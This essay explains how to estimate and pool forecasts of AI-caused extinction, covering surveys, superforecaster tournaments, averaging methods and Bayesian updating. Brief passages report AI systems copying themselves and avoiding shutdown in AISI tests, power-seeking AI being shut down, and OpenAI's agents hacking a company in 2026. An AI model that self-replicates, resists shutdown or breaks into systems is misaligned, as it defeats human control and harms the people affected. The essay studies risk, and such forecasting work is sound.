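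A model with four cases doesn't need a simulation because we can add up the rows by hand. A simulation becomes useful when there are many variables, or when an input can take any value within a range.

### Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow argued that forecasters had overlooked the effect of this kind of uncertainty. Froolow entered the essay, "Dissolving AI Risk", in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that estimated about a 15% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives.

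Froolow surveyed 42 readers of AI risk forums about the probabilities of steps like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds advanced AI. Multiplying the group's central answers gave 18.7%. Froolow then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, drawing the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent. Just over half of these forecasts gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%.

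Many of the forecasts came out low because one low answer sharply reduces the product, and a high answer to another question cannot offset it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100%, the highest possible, leaves the product at 1.3%.

The headline figure also depends on the kind of average. Froolow converted each synthetic forecast to odds and took their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the odds are 1/99 and 1. Their geometric mean is about 0.1, which is a probability of 9%. The ordinary mean of the two forecasts is 25.5%. The ordinary mean of Froolow's 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

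Froolow chose the geometric mean because it often works well for combining different people's forecasts (see the next section). But Froolow also interpreted the synthetic forecasts as possible worlds, and concluded that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%. On that interpretation, the headline figure is too low. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5% to the probability of catastrophe.

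### Why the mean answers the question

Suppose disaster happens only if two things both go wrong. The probability that each goes wrong is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the forecaster considers the two values equally likely.

| First factor | Second factor | Product | Chance if independent | Chance if fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 25% | 0% |
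| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 25% | 50% |

If the factors are independent, the median product is 0.09 and the mean is 0.25. Entering 0.5 for each factor would also give 0.25, so her uncertainty lowers the median but leaves the mean unchanged. The ratio of mean to median grows in longer chains. With six such factors, the median is 0.0007 and the mean is 0.016.

Martin and colleagues explain this with a standard formula, in which E stands for the mean:

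*E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)*

The last term is the covariance, which measures how far *x* and *y* tend to be high or low together. If they are independent, it is zero, and the mean of the product equals the product of the means. As uncertainty around Carlsmith's credences gradually increased in the Analytica model, the median risk estimate fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moved. Martin and colleagues therefore call the apparent fall in risk an illusion.

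The mean is the right summary because, by the law of total probability, the overall risk is the risk in each possible situation, weighted by that situation's probability and added up. The illustrative model produced 5.4% this way. It gives a 60% chance of a slow takeoff, in which the risk is 2.0%, and a 40% chance of a fast one, in which it is 10.6%. If only takeoff speed is considered, the median risk is 2.0%, but reporting that figure would ignore fast takeoffs, which account for most of the risk.

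The median also depends on how the forecaster frames the problem. In the example above, disaster needed two things to go wrong. If survival instead needs two things to go right, each with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, the mean risk of disaster is 0.75 and the median is 0.91. Judged by the median, uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous, but the mean is again the same as it would be if both probabilities were 0.5.

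Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there seem to be so many places for them. Uncertainty has a real effect in that case, because the paper estimates the probability that the number of civilisations is zero, which depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion alien civilisations or none, the mean would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that we are alone. For AI, the question is whether a disaster happens, and the probability of that is the mean of the distribution.

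### When the uncertainties are correlated

In the two-factor example, full correlation adds a covariance of 0.16 to the mean, raising it from 0.25 to 0.41. So uncertainty about the inputs can change the answer if the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction.

In Froolow's survey, multiplying the ordinary means of the answers to each question gives 9.74%, almost the same as the 9.65% average of the synthetic forecasts, as the formula predicts for independent draws. But when Froolow multiplied each respondent's own answers together and then averaged the results, the figure was about 17.3%. The comparison is inexact because some answers were missing, but most of the difference probably arises because people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. The synthetic forecasts lost that pattern because they drew each answer from a different person.

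One reader of the essay illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. The first gives each of six steps a 10% probability, for an overall probability of one in a million, and the second gives each step 99%, for an overall probability of 94%. The average of the two overall probabilities is 47%. If we instead pick one of the two forecasters at random for each step, the mean is 2.6%, because all six probabilities come from the second forecaster in only one draw out of 64.

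Whether to keep each person's answers together or mix them depends on why the two disagree. If one of them understands AI and the other doesn't, whoever is right about the first step is probably right about the rest, and we should keep each person's answers together. If each is right about some steps for unrelated reasons, mixing their answers is more reasonable. The first explanation seems closer to the truth for AI risk, because someone who is wrong about how well people can correct faulty systems will also be wrong about alignment, the response and the outcome of a takeover attempt. The Analytica model treats the premises as independent, though Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the covariances are probably not zero.

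The same correction applies to the illustrative model. Suppose the forecaster thinks it equally likely that all her figures for misaligned power-seeking should be halved or that they should all be multiplied by 1.5, and thinks the same about her figures for success.

| | Possible results | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 1.4%, 4.1%, 4.1%, 12.2% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Errors fully correlated | 1.4%, 12.2% | No single value | 6.8% |

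She has not changed her best guess for any input, but if she expects her errors to be correlated, her estimate should rise from 5.4% to 6.8%. A Monte Carlo simulation won't include this increase unless it samples the inputs jointly, for example by first drawing whether AI is easy or hard to control and then choosing both sets of figures to match.

Simulation doesn't correct mistakes in a model's structure. In a later essay, Froolow pointed out that Carlsmith's chain ignores the order of events. If researchers solve alignment first, or another catastrophe strikes first, the AI takeover never happens. When Froolow rebuilt the chain as a race between these outcomes, using much the same survey answers, the estimated risk fell by roughly a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The size of the reduction depends on rough guesses about how long alignment will take, and on treating it as a problem that researchers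 solve completely in a single step.

### What the spread is good for

The spread of possible probabilities still matters for decisions. Froolow gives the example of someone who buys a house and learns that it has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells her that a bad electrician called Smith wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have 1%. For the average to be 10%, the chance that Smith wired her house must be about 18%.

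Until she finds out who did the wiring, 10% is the right figure for next year's insurance. But she should not plan as if the risk were 10%, because the risk for her house is either higher or lower than that. She should find out which electrician did the work, then either replace the wiring or stop worrying. If every house had the same 10% risk, knowing the electrician would not help her.

The illustrative model gives a similar reason to study takeoff speed. Suppose a government would accept a costly limit on AI development only if the risk of extinction were above 8%. The model's current estimate is 5.4%, so the government would not act. If research could establish which kind of takeoff to expect, the estimate would move to either 10.6% or 2.0%, and the government would act at 10.6%. The research could therefore change the decision, even though its expected effect on the estimate is zero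 (0.4 × 10.6% + 0.6 × 2.0% = 5.4%).

Froolow used the survey to find the questions whose answers best separated low-risk forecasts from high-risk ones. One of the most useful questions was whether people could contain a misaligned AI that was trying to disempower them. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, and the others put it at roughly even. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about this step, which strengthens the case for studying it.

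However, the spread of answers in a survey differs from the spread of risks across possible worlds. Two people might both put the probability of disaster at 50%. One thinks the outcome depends on luck that nobody can predict. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Alignment research could move the second person's estimate close to 0% or 100%, but it would hardly change the first person's. A survey that asks only for one probability records the same answer from both.

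The spread also changes the estimate when the same unknown affects many years. A house with a constant 10% risk each year has a 65% chance of burning down within ten years. For the buyer who doesn't know who wired her house, the chance is only 26%, because a house that Smith wired will almost certainly burn down and one that he didn't wire will probably survive. Each year without a fire is also evidence that she has one of the safer houses.

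A forecaster who uses a yearly risk of extinction should make the same adjustment, by working out the total risk under each rate she considers possible and then averaging the totals. Suppose she thinks the yearly risk from 2027 onwards is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability. The total risk by the end of 2100 is 7% at the lower rate and 76% at the higher rate, which gives an average of 41%. If she instead applied the average rate of 1% to every year, she would get 52.5%, which is too high.

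## Comparing the result with experts, forecasters and past predictions

A forecaster chooses every number in her estimate, so a single bias can distort all of them. If she underrates people's ability to correct faulty machines, her probabilities of failed alignment, failed response and takeover will all be too high, and rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the problem. She therefore needs figures that don't depend on her own judgement. AI researchers may know technical facts she has missed, successful forecasters may handle uncertain evidence better than she does, and history gives some idea of how often similar predictions came true. These comparisons can't confirm her number, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but if her result is ten times everyone else's, she should be able to explain why.

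She also has to compare estimates of the same event. The illustrative model in the last section gives a 5.9% chance of extinction by 2050, including extinction caused by misuse. It gives about an 11% chance of either a takeover or extinction, which is the better figure to compare with surveys that count disempowerment.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. One question asked for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because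 a minority gave very high answers.

Grace and colleagues gave other versions of the question to random subsets of the respondents. In one version, they asked about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the 5% for the version that named no cause or deadline, even though the narrower event cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A version with a 100-year deadline also had a median of 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

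Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The respondents' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, but within 34 years when they named a year and asked for the probability. The combined date was 2047 for every task but 2116 for every occupation, though an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. A forecaster who takes an arrival date from this survey can therefore shift it by decades by choosing a different question.

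AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. On the general question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

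The doubled median suggests a larger change than the mean does. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds. Only 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher, so the median barely reached 10%. The survey is also older than its publication date suggests. Respondents answered it a year and a half before the incidents of July 2026.

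People who repeat a survey's estimate often change the event it refers to. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the respondents had also counted disempowerment. If, for illustration, half of each respondent's probability was for extinction, the median probability of extinction would be 5%.

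### Who answers and who doesn't

About 15% of the people invited to take the survey in 2023 replied, and about 10% did in 2024. One reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups of researchers they could compare had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about those groups, but they could not check whether people who never answered held different opinions.

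Suppose this bias made researchers who put the risk at 10% or more twice as likely to reply as the others. They make up 51% of respondents, so they would still make up 0.255 / (0.255 + 0.49) = 34% of everyone invited. The median for everyone invited would then be below 10%. It would still be above 1%, because a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

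Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey on other grounds, including its links to effective altruism. Those links are a good reason to examine the wording and sampling closely, but they are not evidence that the respondents misreported their views.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' sample, since those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. But these interviews don't fill the gap. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports, from Palisade's own account, that Palisade found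 people through its contacts and that those who agreed mostly had something to say.

Insiders' estimates also cover different periods and assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) notes that Irving set no deadline in the statement it cites, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these with Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% over ten years would not give a probability for any particular period or set of conditions.

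Selection can strongly affect survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. The question also differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the more than two years between the surveys.

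Selection can also lower estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. If low estimates come mainly from people who haven't encountered the arguments, those estimates deserve less weight. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the experts who know the most about safety are also more likely to have been worried from the start.

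Averaging survey answers can also leave out people who think the risk can't be estimated. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors gave 60–80%, others considered the risk low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

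AI researchers still seem to disagree after the events of 2026. In a newer poll of 103 AI researchers, run by the website Cybernews in early October, more than four in ten put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* With so few respondents, chance alone could move that share by nearly ten percentage points in either direction.

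### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The figures of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by AI by 2100 come from this tournament. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The AI experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%. Months of argument did little to bring the groups' forecasts closer.

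In 2025, the institute scored some of the tournament's short-range questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The questions included results on three AI benchmarks and the date when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to the mathematics result, which came in July 2025.

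On AI progress, this favours the experts by a factor of about 2.5 (24.6 / 9.7). The four questions shouldn't count as independent evidence, because anyone who expected rapid progress would have done better on all of them. Across all subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how much extinction risk they expected.

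The superforecasters' record is a good reason not to use their dates for AI progress. It is a weaker reason to reject their extinction estimates, which depend mostly on what happens after powerful AI arrives. Superforecasters also doubted the later steps when they assessed Carlsmith's six premises. However, someone who underestimates what AI can do in mathematics may also underestimate what it could do in a conflict with people.

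### Why the two sides disagree

The institute's adversarial collaboration, which produced the medians of 20% and 0.12%, was meant to find out why the two sides disagreed. The organisers chose 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics because they disagreed strongly. The concerned participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two medians differ by a factor of 167, compared with eight in the tournament, so they are better evidence about why people disagree than about how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are.

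The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about four later questions:

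- how long it would take AI to go far beyond humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond

The two groups disagreed widely about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar probabilities (40% and 30%) to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics also considered their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. Their 0.12% doesn't mean they thought AI was safe, since they mostly expected any disaster to come later.

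The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change both groups' forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts. The sceptics put more weight on real demonstrations than on theory, and there have been some demonstrations since 2023. In AISI's tests, for example, models' success rate at copying themselves rose above 60%. These results are a reason to raise the sceptics' old estimate somewhat, though AISI ran the tests in controlled environments.

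Some of the disagreement is about what to assume before looking at AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a long argument, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. The same reader added that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe the argument, because it makes their work some of the most important in history.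 These are fair reasons for caution, but a habit of expecting slow change may also explain why superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

In late spring 2026 the institute asked experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public about AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes the institute's panel as the best attempt of its kind. The article's own answer to whether AI will kill us all is "probably not", though it finds the odds disturbingly high. The estimate Harford described, below 5% by 2050, is for an event of about the same size and may come from the same panel. If, for illustration, one in ten such disasters killed everyone, a 5% chance of disaster would mean a 0.5% chance of extinction.

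The panel's main advantage is that the institute will score its members on questions about AI. For example, Portfolio reports that the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. In a few years, we will know which group was closer. Such results will show who understands AI progress, but they won't settle who is right about extinction.

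### When 241 models agree

Agreement among many forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached their estimates independently. Suppose two advisers both start at 10%, and each finds different evidence that raises her estimate to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so someone who learns of both should estimate 36%. If both advisers had instead read the same article, the estimate should stay at 20%, however many other forecasters had also read it.

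In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, five times at each available reasoning setting. At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10.0%. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the human researchers.

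The models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, which include published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment training. At least half of the models came out before AI Impacts published its new median of 10% in September 2026, so those models can't have copied the figure from the published results, although 10% was already a common number in discussions of AI risk.

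A standard formula shows how little a large number of correlated answers can add. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *c*, averaging *n* of them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)*

With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth 241 / 121, or about two independent forecasters.

Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer kept the same best guess but allowed for higher risks. These patterns could mean that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, or only that they retain more of the literature about it from training. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and seeing whether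 its answer changes.

Estimates from people in the same community also tend to move together. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration came through overlapping networks, and superforecasters often share training and habits of reasoning. Both groups in that study found it highly informative to learn whether their peers would change their minds, which may be sensible but makes their estimates less independent.

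### Reference classes

A forecaster can also look at how often similar events have happened. For events that have never happened, people often use Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after *n* trials without the event, the probability that it happens in the next trial is 1 / (*n* + 2). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that naively applying this rule gives at most around 1%, and contrasts this with the new ways people could now cause their own extinction.

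The result depends on what counts as a trial. If we count ten earlier transformative technologies, such as farming, steam power and electricity, none of which wiped out humanity, the rule gives 1/12, or 8.3%. If we divide the same history into 50 technologies, it gives 1/52, or 1.9%. Both estimates are based on technologies that couldn't make their own plans.

Failed predictions of doom suggest a lower figure. After 100 failures, the rule gives about 1%. These failures show that people are easily persuaded that the end is near. But the record contains only failures partly because nobody would be here to count a correct prediction of extinction. Warnings about smaller disasters have sometimes been right, as when epidemiologists warned of a pandemic in the years before Covid-19. Many failed prophecies also had no evidence behind them, while AI researchers can point to experiments.

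Comparing AI to a new dominant species suggests a much higher probability, since humans drove many large mammals to extinction. But rats and crows did well, and chimpanzees survive with no say in their future, so the comparison supports disempowerment more strongly than extinction. It also assumes that AI will be more like a rival species than a tool. According to Growiec and Prettner, Field found that experts are split on this, with one camp seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

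These classes conflict because each keeps one feature of AI and ignores the others. A forecaster can give each class a weight for how well it fits. Suppose, for illustration, that she puts the risk at 1% from failed predictions, 2% from technologies and 30% from new species, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%:

*0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.2%*

The species comparison accounts for 6 of the 7.2 percentage points. If she cuts its weight to 5% and divides the rest equally among the other comparisons, the total falls to 2.9%. To choose the weights, she has to decide whether AI is more like a steam engine or a new species, which involves the arguments about how AI works that the outside view was meant to avoid.

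### Averaging forecasts that differ fiftyfold

Suppose one group says 0.4% and another says 20%. The arithmetic mean is (0.4 + 20) / 2 = 10.2%. The geometric mean of odds, which Froolow used, is much lower:

*Odds: 0.004 / 0.996 = 0.0040 and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25*

*√(0.0040 × 0.25) = 0.0317, which is a probability of 3.1%*

The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of more than three, although both groups' forecasts stay the same.

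The arithmetic mean is right if one of the groups basically understands the situation and she can't tell which. An even chance that the risk is 20% contributes 10 percentage points on its own. That condition seems to fit the adversarial collaboration, where the groups had different pictures of how the world works. But giving the groups equal weight is also a judgement. If she thinks the sceptics are four times as likely to be right, the weighted mean is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.3%.

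The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both groups are making noisy estimates from the same evidence and are as likely to overestimate by a given factor as to underestimate by it. It has often scored better than the arithmetic mean on forecasting platform questions whose outcomes are known. Those questions rarely involve fiftyfold disagreements about something that has never happened, so that record only modestly supports using it here.

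The geometric method also gives the same result whether she pools the estimates before or after updating them on new evidence. If both groups learn something five times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, their estimates rise to 2.0% and 55.6%. The pooled estimate is then 13.7% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 10.2% gives 36%, but averaging the updated estimates gives only 29%. These differ because the evidence should also shift weight towards the group that had thought it more likely. If she adjusts the weights, she gets 36% either way.

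Extreme answers can distort the geometric mean of odds. Huang's 0% would bring any group's result to zero. Pooling Yampolskiy's 99.99% with an answer of 0.4% gives 86%, compared with 50% by the arithmetic mean, so the method can give too much weight to overconfident answers in either direction. For a large survey with many answers of 0%, the median is a safer summary of typical opinion, though it ignores how high the highest answers are.

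### Weighing the model against the outside view

The illustrative model's result looks very different depending on which outside figure it is compared with. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

| Group | Event and deadline | Group's answer | Model's closest figure, by 2050 |
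|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 11% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 5.9% |
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% | 5.9% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 5.9% |

The model's results are unremarkable compared with the researchers' estimates. But its extinction probability is about twice the figures from the tournament's experts and Metaculus, and 16 times the superforecasters' figure, even though its deadline is 50 years earlier. A forecaster with these results should look for the step that causes the gap before averaging the estimates. The most likely cause is the assumption that half of all takeovers kill everyone by 2050.

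If she still disagrees after checking, she can combine the two figures. Suppose her outside view is 1% for extinction by 2050.

| Weight on the model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 3.8% |

The model should get more weight where it uses measurements that the outside group did not have, such as recent data on compute or the incidents of 2026, and less where its inputs are guesses or the estimator would find one answer embarrassing. Outside forecasts should count for less as they age. The tournament's forecasts are four years old, and its participants underestimated much of the AI progress that followed.

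Outside forecasts may also assume a different response from governments. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may expect a ban or strict regulation, so their low numbers don't show that regulation is unnecessary. Averaging such a forecast with the result of a model that assumes no new laws combines answers to two different questions.

Finally, she should check whether her model already relies on the outside estimates. If she used the superforecasters' probability that people fail to regain control, averaging her result with their overall estimate counts their opinion twice.

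## Revising, reporting and judging an estimate

Suppose a forecaster has compared her model with outside forecasts and settled on a 5% chance of extinction by 2050. She should decide what would change that number before new evidence arrives, because people can easily interpret an event afterward to fit what they already believed. For example, they can call the July break-in at Hugging Face an isolated accident or proof that AI is dangerous, depending on their prior view, without having to say what they would have concluded if July had passed without incident.

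For each sign she plans to watch for, she writes down a deadline, how likely the sign is if AI is going to cause extinction by 2050, and how likely it is otherwise.

### Updating the whole estimate

Suppose a warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if AI will cause human extinction and a 30% chance if it won't.

*P(sign) = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.03 + 0.285 = 0.315*

*P(extinction given sign) = 0.03 / 0.315 = 9.5%*

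*P(extinction given no sign) = (0.05 × 0.4) / 0.685 = 2.9%*

*Average, weighted by how likely each result is: 0.315 × 9.5% + 0.685 × 2.9% = 5%*

The average of her possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the 5% she started with. Her estimate will probably fall by about two percentage points, but a smaller chance that it will rise by four and a half balances this.

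If she can predict that her estimate will rise, it is too low now. Suppose she says 5% but is also 90% sure that the sign will appear. She then expects to end up at 0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 2.9% = 8.8%, so either the 5% is too low or the sign is weaker evidence than she thought. If she keeps both the 5% and the 90%, seeing the sign can raise her estimate to at most 0.05 / 0.9 = 5.6%. Similarly, someone who has raised her estimate after each of the last five model releases and expects to raise it again after the next should raise it now. The past increases alone don't show that she made a mistake, because they could be chance.

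An estimate should also fall when an expected warning sign does not appear. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group would be less worried if, by 2030, evaluators had not found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

A forecaster who has already updated her probability that alignment is hard because of an incident should not separately adjust her total probability of extinction for the same incident, because the total already includes that change.

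### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find signs worth watching for. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change this estimate, usually one event for each of three dates. These events form a conditional tree, which branches according to whether each event happens and gives a revised probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

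The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, most with exact conditions for a yes or no. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick answers, and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered some of the same questions.

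The researchers scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove on average. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The warning sign in the example above would score 4.6%:

*Uncertainty at 5%: 0.1985*

*Expected uncertainty afterwards: 0.315 × 0.3145 + 0.685 × 0.1319 = 0.1894*

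*Share removed: (0.1985 − 0.1894) / 0.1985 = 4.6%*

The table gives the average scores of some of the most informative questions.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the world's response has not reduced the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
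| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think small groups will be able to afford to make extinction-level pathogens | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

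The superforecasters learned most from events in which AI does visible harm, and the experts learned most from the state of alignment. The last event moved the groups in opposite directions, multiplying the experts' estimates by 1.5 on average and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without aligned AI in 2070 would probably have no very powerful AI. Two people's estimates can therefore move further apart even when they agree on what happened, unless they agreed beforehand on what it would mean.

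The rankings of individual questions are fragile, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The superforecasters' high score for the question about AI shutting people out comes mostly from one person, who gave that event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The evidence that the method beats choosing popular questions is stronger. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular ones from forecasting websites. Popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models scored almost zero.

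The scores also depend on people predicting how they would change their own minds, which they may do badly. Many participants at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability. In a follow-up several months later, two of seven superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction, perhaps because of events or because the exercise made them think through more scenarios. The seven then gave an average estimate of 0.94%. If four of the worst events all happened, these sceptics expected to multiply it by 10.7, to about 10%, which would make them as worried as many AI researchers are now.

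The July break-in shows why the exact wording matters. The power-seeking question resolves yes only if an AI system that cost over $5 million does something like hacking and developers then try to disable or destroy it. OpenAI's agents hacked a company and OpenAI later paused training, but it is debatable whether a pause counts as disabling a system. If it does, the superforecasters' answers imply that they should more than double their estimates. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the extinction question and four of the most informative signs, so readers can record their own answers before the events.

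### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

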